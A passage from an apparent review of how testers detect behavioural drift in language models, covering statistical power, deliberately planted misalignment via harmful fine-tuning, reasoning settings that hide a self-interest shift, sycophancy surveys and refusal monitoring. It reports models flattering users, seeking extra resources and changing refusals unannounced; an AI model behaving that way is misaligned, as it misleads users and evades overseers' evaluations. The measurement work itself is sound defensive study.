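An answer counts as aligned here if the model declines the extra resources or refuses the harmful request. The self-interest test was most precise when nearly all the answers were aligned, because a rate near 0% or 100% varies less by chance. Detecting a 5-point shift in the noisier settings would take 50 to 140 questions instead of 30.

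Six paraphrases and two rounds of answers gave Kaplan 360 answers per model, but they did not add much precision for Llama. By the simple formula, 360 independent, unpaired answers from each model would give a minimum detectable effect of about 10 points. Kaplan's largest minimum detectable effect is 10.8 points, so the correlation between paraphrases cancelled any precision gained from pairing.

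These limits come from standard errors, not from how often repeated tests detected a shift of known size. The experiment controls the dose of harmful training, but nobody knows in advance how far a given dose will move behaviour. With reasoning off, a 25% dose lowered Qwen's aligned self-interest answers by 4.7 points, but the interval included zero. The same model gave harmful answers to 8% of medical questions, compared with none at zero dose, so the training had changed it. Any effect on self-interest was too small to establish with 30 questions.

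### The same model with reasoning on and off

The next table gives the fall in aligned self-interest answers, in percentage points, compared with the same model trained on correct advice.

| Harmful share of training answers | 25% | 50% | 75% | 90% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, reasoning on | 0.0 | 0.9 | 1.2 | 8.7 | 12.1 |
| Qwen, reasoning off | 4.7 | 15.0 | 30.4 | 36.1 | 42.9 |
| Llama | – | – | 18.6 | 26.5 | 30.6 |

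At a 75% dose, Qwen with reasoning on was indistinguishable from the version trained on correct advice. An equivalence test showed that any shift was smaller than about 3 points, though that bound ignores the variation between servers. With reasoning off, the same weights showed a shift of 30.4 points. Two later runs without reasoning measured shifts of 20.9 and 22.9 points, so it is more certain that there is a shift than how large it is.

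The change therefore did not show in the more precise setting. With reasoning on, Qwen's answers really were about as aligned as before, so a user who always left it on would have noticed nothing. But operators often shorten reasoning or switch it off to save time and money. A tester who used only the default setting would have certified a model that behaved quite differently in a cheaper setting.

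It is not clear why reasoning hides the shift. The training examples contained no written reasoning, so they may have changed mainly how Qwen answers directly. Reasoning may also restore the effect of the original safety training. It also pushes every version towards 100% aligned, which leaves little room for differences. This ceiling explains part of the effect, but Kaplan points out that it could not account for 30 points. As few as 256 tokens of reasoning, often cut off before it was complete, reduced the shift at a 75% dose from about 21 points to 5. When Kaplan substituted 256 tokens of repeated dots, the shift fell only from 23 points to 15, a reduction within the noise.

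A change in the reasoning setting can also create apparent drift. The version of Qwen trained on correct advice gave aligned self-interest answers 84% of the time with no reasoning and 97% with up to 4,096 tokens of reasoning. If a developer raised the default amount of reasoning between two releases, the measured rate could move by that much with no change in the weights. To tell this effect from a change in the weights, the tester has to compare releases at the same setting. A model that reasons is worth testing with reasoning both on and off.

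Whether the tests can detect a change also depends on how the tester handles unfinished answers. Fine-tuned versions of Qwen often ran out of tokens before answering, and in the main experiment Kaplan discarded those attempts and asked again. When Kaplan instead cut the reasoning off at 4,096 tokens and made the model answer, a shift of about 4 points became detectable at the 75% dose. The longest reasoning may have come before the worst answers, in which case discarding those attempts made the model look better.

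All of this comes from one 9-billion-parameter model. Reasoning might hide more or less of a change in a larger one.

### An overall score that missed the change

Kaplan chose the self-interest and oversight batteries after a preliminary run with 47 questions covering seven kinds of behaviour. Training entirely on harmful advice lowered the overall share of aligned answers by 2.6 points (interval −8.2 to +2.4), which is not a clear change. On the self-interest questions alone, the share fell by about 18 points.

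Averaging explains much of this. If seven behaviours count equally, an 18-point fall in one lowers the average by only 2.6 points. The preliminary run's interval suggests that it could reliably detect an overall change of about 7.6 points or more.

The biggest change found by searching through the separate scores is likely to be an overestimate. Kaplan therefore wrote new questions for the main experiment, where the measured fall in self-interest was 12 points instead of 18.

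### Detecting losses of less than one point

Tests with tens of thousands of items can detect much smaller changes. In *When LLMs get significantly worse*, Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026) compared open models with versions altered to run faster or more cheaply. Some alterations, such as moving to different hardware, should in theory make no difference, so they serve as null tests. Others reduce the precision of the model's stored numbers and may lower its accuracy. The researchers used a one-sided McNemar's test on up to 25,282 items from six ability benchmarks.

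The four theoretically harmless alterations to Llama 3.1 8B changed the score on 1.3% to 2.8% of items. Gains and losses roughly balanced, and the test flagged none of the four. Storing part of the same model's working memory at 8-bit precision lowered accuracy by 0.79 points, far more than chance would explain.

With all the benchmarks pooled, the smallest loss the test flagged was 0.29 points, from the same alteration to a 70-billion-parameter Llama. Of 20,282 items, the altered model got 453 wrong that the original had answered correctly, and 395 right that the original had missed. The one-sided *p*-value was 0.025. Kübler and colleagues say that losses of this size can be "confidently attributed to actual degradations". That is too strong for this case, because a two-sided test gives a *p*-value of about 0.05, and their rule flags a model if any one of three tests is significant, which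 could in principle produce false alarms up to 15% of the time.

With 20,282 items, a true loss of 0.29 points would be significant in a two-sided test only about half the time. Reaching 80% power would take about 40,000 items, even though these two models disagreed on just 4.2% of them. If two releases disagreed on 20% of items, detecting the same loss with 80% power would take about 190,000 items. Few behaviour tests have close to that many independent scenarios.

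Dropping items on which the models are unlikely to disagree reduces the computation a test needs. Kübler and colleagues ran Llama 3.1 8B ten times on a 12,032-item benchmark and removed almost half the items, mainly those whose result never varied. The remaining items contained 86% of the model's disagreements with one altered version and 89% of those with another. Dropping items is riskier over a long series of releases, because a later model may start to flatter the user on an item where today's model never does.

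Their results also include a case like Kaplan's preliminary run. One altered Llama lost only 0.11 points overall, but on a set of 1,192 graduate-level questions, it missed 17 that the original had answered correctly and correctly answered 4 that the original had missed. A test based on the largest drop on any single benchmark flagged this model, while the pooled test did not. The flag may still be due to chance, since the researchers ran three tests on each of 17 comparisons.

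A large difference can come from the software running the model instead of the model itself. A 4-bit version of the 70-billion-parameter Llama lost 39 points in one serving program but far fewer in another, so the researchers concluded that the first program probably had a bug.

Testers can check very cheaply whether a model has changed at all. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, made 58 altered versions of each of five open models, in graded sizes. They sent each version a single letter as a prompt and recorded the probabilities it gave to possible first tokens. This method detected changes as small as one step of fine-tuning, and hourly checks for a year would cost about 14 cents at GPT-4.1 prices. But a shift in these probabilities doesn't show whether the model has become more or less sycophantic. Successive releases always differ, so the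 method is mainly useful for noticing an unannounced change to the model behind an alias.

### Checking results as they arrive

An ordinary significance test assumes that the tester fixes the number of items in advance. A tester who checks the results after every batch and stops at the first significant one will get too many false alarms. Farran (2026), in *When Your Model Stops Working*, notes that a test repeated indefinitely in this way will eventually raise a false alarm. In Li's experiments (*Who Drifted*, 2026), an ordinary 5% test, rerun with each new observation, raised a false alarm in 75% of data streams in which nothing had changed.

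*An Auditing Test To Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models* (Richter, He and colleagues, 2024) solves this problem with a test based on betting. In a simplified version for refusals, the tester starts with 1 unit of imaginary money. Each time two releases disagree on an item, the tester bets a fifth of the current money that the new release is the one that refused. A win multiplies the money by 1.2, and a loss multiplies it by 0.8.

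If the refusal rate has not changed, wins and losses are equally likely, and the expected amount of money stays at 1. A theorem called Ville's inequality then limits the chance of the money ever reaching 20 to at most 1 in 20. The tester can check the total after every item, raise the alarm at 20, and still keep the false-alarm rate to 5% or less. Statisticians call such a test anytime-valid. In the earlier refusal example, with 48 disagreements in one direction and 24 in the other, the money would end at about 30, enough to raise the alarm.

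The full version of the test accepts any score between 0 and 1 and uses a small neural network that learns from earlier batches how to bet. It can detect a change in the spread of the scores as well as in their average. This could help it detect rare but extreme behaviour, though the researchers warn that it isn't designed to find highly isolated changes such as a hidden trigger.

Richter and colleagues planted changes by fine-tuning three open models on unsafe answers, and saved ten versions of each during training. An automated scorer rated how toxic the answers were. Unlike Kaplan, they measured power directly by repeating the test 48 times on each version. For Llama 3, the test detected even the versions closest to the original nearly 80% of the time with up to 2,000 prompts. Detecting larger changes took only hundreds of prompts. In a comparison of translation quality between two quite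 different models, 100 samples were nearly always enough to detect the difference.

When each unaltered model was compared with itself, the betting test raised one false alarm in 24 runs for one model and none for the other two. An ordinary test repeated after every batch raised two in 24 for two of the models and none for the third. These counts are too small to show a difference between the tests, so Li's 75% is much better evidence of the harm from repeated testing.

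The basic betting test is too sensitive for comparing releases. With enough prompts, it will detect any difference that the network can learn, however small, and two releases will nearly always differ a little. Richter and colleagues therefore let the tester set a tolerance. One tolerance they used was the difference produced by changing a single model's sampling settings. At that tolerance, the test still detected all five versions of Llama 3 that they had trained on unrelated tasks, using up to 4,000 prompts. For a series of releases, the tolerance would also have to allow for ordinary variation between releases, or the test would raise false alarms.

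Li uses the same kind of betting to tell whether a change came from the model or the judge. The current judge keeps rescoring a fixed set of responses that people have already scored. Since the responses never change, only a change in the judge can move their scores. When Li secretly replaced one Gemini model with another as the judge, the method attributed the change to the judge in all 60 runs.

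### From one planted step to a series of releases

Every planted change here is a single step between two models. The sensitivity results carry over to releases when the change is also a step, or when a tester compares a new release with one old enough for the drift to have built up. Suppose self-interest worsens by 1 point per release. With Kaplan's 30 questions, a tester could reliably detect the accumulated change after about four releases if the model starts at 95% aligned, and after seven to eleven in the noisier settings. Detecting the change from a single release would take about 300 questions near 95%, and roughly 1,300 to 3,500 in the noisier settings.

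Establishing a trend also requires an estimate of between-release scatter, which experiments like these can't provide. Kaplan changed only the dose, whereas a developer may change the training data, the methods and the base model all at once. Those changes cause the scatter and leave an outside tester without a baseline like Kaplan's model trained on correct advice.

Kaplan repeated three of the fine-tunes with a different random seed. Between seeds, the measured shifts on self-interest differed by 0.3 and 1.1 points for Qwen with reasoning on, and by 5.3 points for Llama. These differences include test noise, and the only training randomness they reflect comes from a short final stage, so they are weak evidence of how much full releases vary.

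The planted changes may also be easier to find than natural ones. Kaplan used training data already known to cause broad misbehaviour, and the main experiment did not measure sycophancy. The dose series also differs from a series of releases, because each version was trained from the same original model rather than from the previous version. A closer imitation would be to train ten versions in succession, raising the dose slightly and making unrelated changes each time, and then check how many versions a tester needs before the trend is clear.

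## What retests of deployed services under one name show

A commercial service can keep the same name when its model changes. Unlike researchers who deliberately change a model, its users don't know when a change happened or what caused it. They can only find out whether the service's behaviour has changed by asking the same questions again and comparing the answers.

### GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in 2023

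In the best-known retest, *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023) gave the same prompts to the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the models then behind ChatGPT. The table gives some of their results for GPT-4. The intervals are calculated from the published rates, assuming the two versions' answers are independent.

| Measure | Items | March (%) | June (%) | Change and 95% interval (points) |
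|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctly labels a number prime or composite | 1,000 | 84.0 | 51.1 | −33 (−37 to −29) |
| Answers a sensitive question directly | 100 | 21 | 5 | −16 (−25 to −7) |
| Gives an opinion in a survey | 1,506 | 97.6 | 22.1 | −76 (−78 to −73) |
| Writes code that runs as delivered | 50 | 52 | 10 | −42 (−58 to −26) |
| Writes code that runs once extra text is removed | 50 | 52 | 70 | +18 (−1 to +37) |

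GPT-3.5 sometimes changed in the opposite direction. Its accuracy at telling prime numbers from composite ones rose from 49.6% to 76.2%, and it answered two sensitive questions in March and eight in June. The increase in answered questions could easily be luck, since chance alone would produce a gap that large about one time in ten.

The June version of GPT-3.5 gave a different opinion from the March version on 27% of the survey questions. To see how much of this was randomness, Chen and colleagues ran each version twice. Answers differed between runs on 2.8% of questions for the March version and 7.0% for the June version, so most of the 27% was a real change. Kaplan's null test uses the same idea. The two repeat-run rates come only from GPT-3.5 on this survey, so they can't be used to judge changes in GPT-4 or on the other tasks. A disagreement rate also can't show whether the model became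 more conservative or more agreeable.

News reports took the results to mean that ChatGPT was getting stupider. Narayanan and Kapoor (2023) replied in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* that people were misreading the paper, because a model can have an ability without displaying it in response to a particular prompt. They also objected that some tasks measured formatting or used a one-sided set of items.

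On the code task, the June version of GPT-4 put quotation marks around its code, probably so that it would display properly on a web page, and the marks stopped the code from running. With the marks removed, the June version did better than the March one, although 50 problems are too few to be sure.

On the number task, the June version called almost every number composite, so it classified 99.8% of the composites correctly but only 2.4% of the primes. Its overall score could therefore have been anywhere between those figures, depending on the mix of primes and composites in the test. Even the balanced test doesn't show that GPT-4 had lost the ability to identify primes, because the two versions responded differently to the prompt's request for step-by-step reasoning. The March version reasoned as asked, writing 638 characters on average, while the June version wrote about four. When the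 prompt didn't ask for reasoning, the March version scored only 59.6%.

The exchange settled less than the headlines suggested. In slides from October 2023, Narayanan and Kapoor concluded that behaviour had changed on certain prompts but that there was no evidence of lost capability. James Zou, a co-author of the paper, said in Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time* that it was "very difficult to say, in general" whether either model was getting better or worse. The exchange did not overturn the finding that a service's behaviour on fixed prompts can change a great deal in three months, which was a problem for anyone whose software ran GPT-4's code automatically.

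Formatting can still distort a retest. Huang (2026), in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, used a script to read short answers from Claude Sonnet 4.6. At the highest reasoning setting, the script rejected 2,400 answers, and all but one were valid answers with emphasis marks around them. If a new release starts putting its answers in bold, a script like this could wrongly record a change in behaviour.

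### Regular checks on refusals

Most retests compare two dates. *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (Dai, Lurie and colleagues, 2025) describes AI Watchman, a system that reruns its test biweekly. It asks models to repeat passages from Wikipedia and records which passages they refuse. The 3,121 passages cover 421 social issues, including gun policy, religion in politics and topics that China censors. During 2025 it monitored GPT-4.1, GPT-5, DeepSeek in English and Chinese, and OpenAI's separate moderation filter.

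Refusal rates ranged from 1.2% to 3.9% across models. If a run uses every passage once and the passages are independent, the standard error is about 0.2 percentage points at the low end of that range and 0.35 at the high end. Comparing two runs could then reliably reveal a rise of about 0.9 points from 1.2%, or 1.5 points from 3.9%. Using the same passages in every run makes smaller rises detectable, but the similarity of passages on the same issue makes rises harder to detect.

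The most interesting changes each affected a single subject. In August 2025, GPT-4.1 began refusing much more material about Israel, and in early September GPT-5 began refusing material about medication abortion. OpenAI had announced neither change. Neither would probably have been noticeable in an overall refusal rate. Dai and colleagues sort the issues into 52 categories, with about 60 passages in each. If a model starts refusing six passages in one category and stops refusing none, the change is significant for that category (*p* = 0.03), but the overall rate rises by only 0.2 percentage points.

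Looking at categories separately also increases the chance of a false alarm. Five monitored series with 52 categories each make 260 comparisons per run, and at the 5% level up to 13 of them could be significant by chance. Readers can usually find a news story that seems to explain such a result. Dai and colleagues tentatively link the two changes to the war in Gaza and a Texas bill on abortion pills, and offer these links as starting points for investigation. The regular schedule helps because a new policy should still be visible in the next run, while a chance result usually won't be.

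### ChatGPT-5 in August and October 2025

*LLM Spirals of Delusion* (Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues, 2026) studied how chatbots respond to people with delusional or conspiratorial ideas. A second language model played the user in 14 conversations of 20 turns each. Graders counted harmful behaviours, such as flattery or treating a delusion as true, and helpful ones, such as disagreeing or suggesting professional help. They weighted each behaviour by its strength.

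The team tested ChatGPT-5 through OpenAI's programming interface (API) in early October 2025 and compared the results with mid-August results from the SpiralBench benchmark, which used the same 14 opening prompts. Harmful behaviour outweighed helpful behaviour by roughly ten to one in August, but helpful behaviour was well ahead in October.

Kirgis and colleagues give no interval for this reversal, but their October data indicate how precise the test was. Human graders gave ChatGPT-5 an average harmful score of 1.95 per turn, with a standard error of 0.65. The error is large because the 280 turns come from only 14 independent conversations. If the August scores were equally noisy, the test could reliably detect only a change of about 2.6, more than the entire October score. It would miss a doubling of harmful behaviour nearly half the time.

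The reversal between August and October is so large that it is unlikely to be noise. ChatGPT-4o scored about the same on both dates, which suggests that the test procedure had not changed much. But the GPT-5 tests used "gpt-5-chat-latest", an alias for whichever snapshot ChatGPT currently uses, so the two results may come from different releases.

Two services under the same name also behaved differently on the same date. ChatGPT-4o had a harmful score of 12.7 through the API and 7.4 in the chat app, with standard errors of about 1.5 and 1.3. A tester who used the API for one release and the chat app for the next could mistake this gap for an improvement.

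### Changes under a fixed identifier

Huang's study comes closer to isolating a change in the service itself, because Anthropic says the weights behind a Claude model ID never change. Huang asked models yes-or-no questions about 20 moral dilemmas and measured how much irrelevant features of the question swayed the answer. One score measured the effect of the order of the options, and another measured the effect of asking whether the model opposed an action instead of whether it approved. A score of zero means no bias.

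Between June and August 2026, with reasoning switched off, the order effect in Claude Sonnet 4.6 shrank from −0.176 to −0.091. The other measure was −0.273 both times. An average of several biases could easily have hidden the change.

The evidence for the change is fairly limited. It comes from 768 trials in 11 matched groups, and Huang describes the size of the change as "not precisely estimated". Two larger comparisons showed falls of 41% to 48%.

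Huang also measured how repeatable the answers were by sending identical prompts again days or weeks later:

| Model | Time between tests | Same answer | Change in average moral stance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 4 weeks | 97.5% | −0.007 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 2 weeks | 98.8% | −0.002 |
| GPT-5.6-Luna | 3 to 14 days | 85.6% | +0.001 |

GPT-5.6-Luna changed about one answer in seven, but the changes cancelled out and its average barely moved.

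The shift of 0.085 in Sonnet 4.6 looks large beside these averages, but the comparison is weak because Huang did not run the repeatability check on that model, and the averages in the table come from thousands of answers and a different measure. Results from smaller samples vary more. On GPT-5.6-Luna, for example, one measure of bias for a single dilemma shifted by 0.17 between two rounds of identical prompts.

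Other changes in Sonnet 4.6 are harder to explain by chance. At the low reasoning setting, it wrote out some reasoning in 59% of runs in June and in none in August. It also began refusing two questions about veterinary dilemmas. Huang found no announcement of these changes and could not identify their cause. The drop in reasoning could by itself change how often a behaviour occurs, as it did in Kaplan's experiments.

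Scarso, Noronha de Almeida and Pina (2026), in *Opaque Epistemic Mediation*, recorded a more abrupt change. They asked models to rate the scientific credibility of an ethnonationalist claim from 0 to 100. In late October 2025, Grok 4's ratings on the web averaged 33 and ranged from 10 to 92. Two weeks later they averaged 71 and hardly varied, with no documented version change. Ratings through the API averaged 24.8 both times, which suggests the change came from something in the web service, such as its standing instructions, and not from the model. These first two rounds were exploratory and used a single claim, so they can't show how Grok treats pseudoscience in general.

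Resellers can also introduce differences. Scarso and colleagues stopped using OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many providers, after ratings obtained through it differed by up to 10 points from those obtained directly from the providers. Kirgis and colleagues ran their API tests through OpenRouter, but it is unlikely to have caused the reversal because the results for ChatGPT-4o were steady.

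### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that flattered people so much that many users called it unusable. Their complaints revealed a problem that testing before release should have caught. Kirgis and colleagues recount that OpenAI withdrew the update after a week and promised to "realign the model's behavior".

Low statistical power is an unlikely explanation. A test with only 200 sycophancy prompts per version can reliably detect a rise in sycophantic replies from 20% to 32%, and a change that people notice in ordinary conversation within days is probably at least that large. This is uncertain because a service with hundreds of millions of users will attract many complaints about even a small change. More likely, the tests didn't measure flattery, or the people who approved the release gave the result too little weight. A larger test of coding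 or factual knowledge would not have helped in either case. Satisfaction ratings could even have favoured the more flattering version, since people often like being flattered.

GPT-4o was still sycophantic after OpenAI withdrew the April update. In the October 2025 tests in the chat app, it scored 1.66 per turn for sycophancy, against 0.78 for ChatGPT-5, a gap of about 0.9 (95% interval roughly 0.3 to 1.5). A check against the previous version could have caught the April update, but it would have missed any sycophancy that version already had.

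### Why two dates cannot show a trend

Two tests can show that a service behaved differently on two dates, but not that its behaviour is drifting in one direction. *ChatLog* (2023) tested how well ChatGPT recognised emotions in text and recorded scores of 24.9% in June 2023, 28.9% in July and 25.1% in September. Tests in June and July alone would have shown an improvement, tests in July and September a decline, and tests in June and September almost no change.

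Two points are too few to estimate the scatter around a trend line, so even the reversal in ChatGPT-5 doesn't indicate what the next version will do. A year of AI Watchman results for GPT-4.1 would reveal changes in how OpenAI runs that model, but would still provide only one data point for a trend across releases.

Unannounced changes to a service also make named releases harder to compare. A paired comparison with 2,000 items can normally detect a rise of 2.6 points from a sycophancy rate of 20%. Suppose unannounced changes shift the measured rate up or down by a typical 2 points from one test date to another. If the tester compares a new release with results saved from an earlier date, the smallest detectable rise grows to about 8.3 points, and even unlimited items would reduce it only to 7.9.

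Testing the old release again alongside the new one removes any shift that affects both. It doesn't remove a change that affects only one, as may have happened with Sonnet 4.6, but comparing the old release's new results with its saved ones can reveal that its behaviour has changed. The comparison needs enough items to be informative. Kaplan points out that Chen and colleagues, *ChatLog*, and Kirgis and colleagues all fail to state how small a change their tests could detect.

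## What surveys of many releases show about sycophancy and refusal

A survey puts the same questions to many old and new releases within a few weeks or months. This gives a tester more data points than the two in a typical retest, and it keeps test conditions much the same across releases. But developers retire old models, which leaves few early data points, and when a survey mixes companies and model sizes, the choice of models can create or hide a trend.

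### A flat trend over 102 models

The broadest survey of sycophancy was part of an economics experiment on whether flattering advice pushes people towards extreme choices. Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, sent 60 opening messages to 102 models from 17 companies. In each message, a user faced a decision and was leaning one way. A judge counted the arguments for and against that leaning in each reply, and the sycophancy score was the share in favour.

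Every model gave more supporting than opposing arguments. Among models released since 2024, the supporting share changed by −0.24 percentage points a year (*p* = 0.766), and Conlon and Schwardmann conclude that there is no trend towards more sycophancy.

The *p*-value shows how large a trend this survey could have missed. A *p*-value of 0.766 means that the estimate lies 0.30 standard errors from zero, so the standard error is about 0.24 / 0.30, or 0.8 points a year. The minimum detectable trend is therefore 2.8 × 0.8, or about 2.3 points a year, which would add up to about 6 points from January 2024 to September 2026. For comparison, when the researchers instructed their own chatbot to be more sycophantic, the supporting share in its conversations rose from 61.9% to 77.3%.

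The data rule out more than the minimum detectable trend of 2.3 points might suggest. That figure is the smallest trend that a repeat of the survey would reliably detect. The 95% interval, which gives the range of trends compatible with the data collected, runs from about −1.8 to +1.3 points a year, so a fast, general rise in this kind of sycophancy is unlikely.

A rise at one company could easily have gone unnoticed. If a company with six of the models became 10 points more sycophantic every year while the others stayed the same, the overall slope would rise by only about 0.6 points a year. A general rise until mid-2025 followed by an equal fall would leave the slope near zero. The slope also depends on the starting date, because the first few models, from before 2024, were moderately less sycophantic than later ones.

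Two details of the scoring could also have hidden a trend. The original judge, Claude Sonnet 4, was no longer available after April 2026, so Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored the models that the researchers added later. If the new judge scored replies 3 points lower than the original would have, and scored only the newest releases, the switch would hide a rise of about 0.8 points a year. The researchers also gave a score of 50% to the 26.9% of replies that contained no arguments on either side. Because these scores are fixed, they shrink any real trend by about a quarter.

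The same figures give a rough idea of how much real models' scores vary. If the releases were evenly spaced, a standard error of 0.8 implies that scores are typically about 6 points above or below the trend line, three times the 2 points assumed in the earlier examples. This variation includes test error and lasting differences between companies, so one company's releases probably vary less. If they varied just as much, eight quarterly releases would be enough to reliably detect only trends of about 10 points a year or more.

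### Newer models resist "right?"

A narrower form of sycophancy has changed a great deal. Parikh (2026), in *This Is a Good Paper, Right?*, asked 106 models about 20 everyday decisions, such as what to name a cat. The user's question was either neutral ("Is Luna the better choice?") or ended with a tag that invites agreement ("Luna is the better choice, right?"). The models could answer only yes or no. Parikh asked about both options in every decision, so a model's preference for one option cancels out. The tag effect is the share of yes answers with the tag minus the share without it.

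In most families, the oldest models agreed slightly more when the user added "right?" and the newest agreed less. The tag effect went from +4 points for GPT-3.5 Turbo to −28 for GPT-6.1 Sol, and from +7 for Claude 3 Haiku to −39 for Claude Sonnet 5.5. It never fell below zero for DeepSeek's models.

To test for a trend, Parikh correlated the tag effect with release order within each of six families, then averaged the results. A correlation of −1 would mean that the tag had a smaller effect on every release than on the one before. The average was −0.50, and almost none of 5,000 random reorderings within the families gave an average that strong.

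Parikh then repeated the survey with two other wordings, and the trend weakened.

| Neutral question | Yes to neutral question | Yes with "right?" | Average tag effect (points) | Correlation with release order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Is Luna the better choice?" | 48% | 41% | −7.1 | −0.50 (*p* < 0.001) |
| The same, after naming both Luna and Willow | 31% | 29% | −1.4 | −0.32 (*p* = 0.022) |
| "Should I go with Luna?" | 71% | 54% | −17.0 | −0.11 (*p* = 0.42) |

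The tag effect depends on the neutral question as much as on the tag. Models often decline to rank two equally good options and say no to both when a prompt names them together, but they can approve of either name when the user asks "Should I go with Luna?" Such changes in wording affect agreement with the tagged version less than agreement with the neutral one. If a new wording raises a model's rate of yes answers by 10 points on the neutral question and about 6 points on the tagged one, the tag effect falls by about 4 points even though the model is the same.

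This explains why the average tag effect changes, but not why the trend weakens. The trend weakens because the effect changes by different amounts in different models. An equal change in every model would leave the correlation the same. Claude 3 Haiku, the oldest Claude model in the survey, goes from +7 under the first wording to −13 under the third, while Claude Fable 5 goes from −32 to −14. The gap between the two models shrinks from 39 points to 1.

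When the prompt named both options, several Claude models answered yes to less than 5% of the neutral questions, so the tag could barely lower that rate. Leaving out the models with very low neutral rates shrinks the second correlation from −0.32 to −0.13.

Even 59 releases in six families are too few to measure these correlations precisely. The family sizes imply a standard error of about 0.14, so the survey could reliably detect only a correlation of about 0.39 or stronger. The third result, −0.11, is compatible with a true correlation anywhere from about −0.38 to +0.16, so the trend may still exist under that wording.

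Part of the original trend comes from a tendency to answer "yes". When Parikh had the models answer with letters instead of "yes" and "no", the effect for the older Qwen 2.5 72B fell from +16 to zero, and the correlation with release order weakened from −0.50 to −0.37. Newer models still showed resistance.

Comparing "right?" with a more tentative tag, "maybe?", avoids the need for a neutral question. Nearly every model answered yes more often to "maybe?" than to "right?", and the average gap was 21 to 30 points, depending on the wording. The correlation between this gap and release order was +0.42, +0.02 and +0.24 under the three wordings, so removing the neutral baseline did not produce a consistent trend either.

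Parikh also retested 91 of the models under the first wording. Their tag effects changed by 4 points on average and their ranking stayed almost the same, but for 22 models the effect gained or lost statistical significance. A monitoring system that reports only whether each release shows a significant effect would have recorded 22 changes even though there was no new release.

### How one test can fall while another stays flat

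Parikh's strongest trend is compatible with the flat trend Conlon and Schwardmann found across 102 models, because the two surveys measure different responses. Models in Conlon and Schwardmann's survey can write a full reply to a user who has a leaning, while those in Parikh's must answer yes or no to a leading question.

Parikh tested a prompt closer to the first situation: "I've settled on Luna. Is it the better choice?" Compared with the neutral question, this raised agreement in 105 of the 106 models, and by 24 points on average. GPT-5.6 Luna's agreement fell by 28 points when the user added "right?" but rose by 48 points when the user had already settled on the name. A model can therefore become less susceptible to one way of asking for agreement and still favour whatever the user prefers.

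Parikh suggests that this could happen if developers train against requests with roughly this form. Sycophancy would then fall on a fixed test but not for users who phrased things differently. The survey can't confirm this explanation, because newer models are also more capable and Parikh gave the later ones more room to reason. Parikh also tested the stages of four open training pipelines, and none of them produced the resistance.

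Parikh also compares releases within model families. Conlon and Schwardmann instead fit one line through models from every company, which can hide a fall within families.

### When model sizes change along with release dates

Model size can distort a trend even within one company. Parikh (2026) encountered this problem in *The One-Word Census*, a survey of conformity, the tendency of models to give the same answers as each other. The survey asked 105 models for one-word examples from 96 categories, such as a tree or a tool, up to eight times each. A model's score, measured in bits, is higher when its answers are rarer among the other models, and each extra bit means its answers are half as common.

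Later releases tended to be more conformist. Across 58 models in six families, the correlation between release order and answer rarity was −0.27 (*p* = 0.042). But the families mix large and small models. Gemini's rarity score, for example, fell from 2.11 bits for 2.5 Pro, a large model, to 1.13 for 3.6 Flash, a smaller one. When the census compared small models only with small ones and large with large, the correlation weakened to −0.12 (*p* = 0.42).

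The evidence doesn't establish that model size explained the trend. The second *p*-value implies a standard error of about 0.15 and an interval from −0.41 to +0.17, which still includes the original estimate of −0.27. But the comparison does show that the first result is not reliable evidence of a change from one generation to the next.

Claude's releases also changed direction, becoming more conformist up to the later Opus 4 models before several newer ones moved back. Opus 4.8 scored 1.21 bits and Fable 5 scored 1.76. Without Claude, the size-matched correlation is −0.40 (*p* = 0.014), but Parikh chose to exclude Claude after seeing the data and treats the result as exploratory. Analysts can usually find a stronger trend if they can choose which families to drop.

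Reasoning settings also change the scores, as they did for self-interest. In 25 models that let users turn reasoning off, the average score was 1.54 bits by default and 2.10 bits without reasoning. The setting had less effect on sycophancy. When Conlon and Schwardmann ran three models at their lowest and highest reasoning settings, the share of supporting arguments changed by only a few points, in no consistent direction.

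### A rise and a reversal in Gemini

A trend line can miss a clear result even in a survey with thousands of answers. In *The Granularity Gap*, Keough (2026) tested eight Gemini models from three generations with 350 prompts that invite flattery or false agreement. A judge scored 8,830 answers from 1 (no sycophancy) to 5 (enthusiastic agreement with a false or harmful idea).

The average score was 1.43 for Gemini 2.0, 1.83 for Gemini 2.5 and 1.48 for Gemini 3.0. A straight line through these averages rises by only 0.025 per generation, and the first and last differ by only 0.05, so neither measure shows the rise at Gemini 2.5 and the fall after it.

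The overall averages also understate the rise. About two thirds of the answers came from conditions in which Keough told the model to check or challenge false claims, and these instructions pushed most scores close to the minimum. Without these instructions, the averages were 1.90, 2.64 and 2.01, so the rise from the first to the second was 0.74 instead of 0.40. On prompts that demanded praise for the user's intelligence or abilities, Gemini 2.5 Pro averaged 4.15.

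Keough compared the generations as separate groups, which makes it possible to detect a rise that later reverses. Gemini 2.5 differed clearly from both 2.0 and 3.0, which did not differ significantly from each other (*p* = 0.14). This is weak evidence that Gemini 3.0 returned to the level of 2.0, because the *p*-value is adjusted for three comparisons and would be about 0.05 without the adjustment. In the answers without extra instructions, 2.0 and 3.0 differed by 0.11, or about two standard errors.

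The mix of model sizes varies here too. The Gemini 2.0 group has no Pro model, and the 3.0 group has no Flash-Lite. Comparing only the Flash models, with all instructions pooled, gives 1.43, 1.71 and 1.53. The figures still rise and then fall, but the rise is 0.28 instead of 0.40.

The judge was Gemini 3.0 Pro Preview, which was also one of the eight models under test and received the lowest score. An outside judge, DeepSeek V3, scored Gemini's answers 0.48 lower on average than the Gemini judge did, so there is no sign that Gemini favoured itself. But the comparison covers only about 54 of those answers. Keough also did not record which judge scored each answer in the main survey, and the program could switch to another Gemini model when it reached a usage limit.

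Three generations are also too few to distinguish a rise and reversal from ordinary variation. Gemini 2.5 may have been an unusually sycophantic generation in a series that otherwise stays level.

### A sudden step in Claude's refusals

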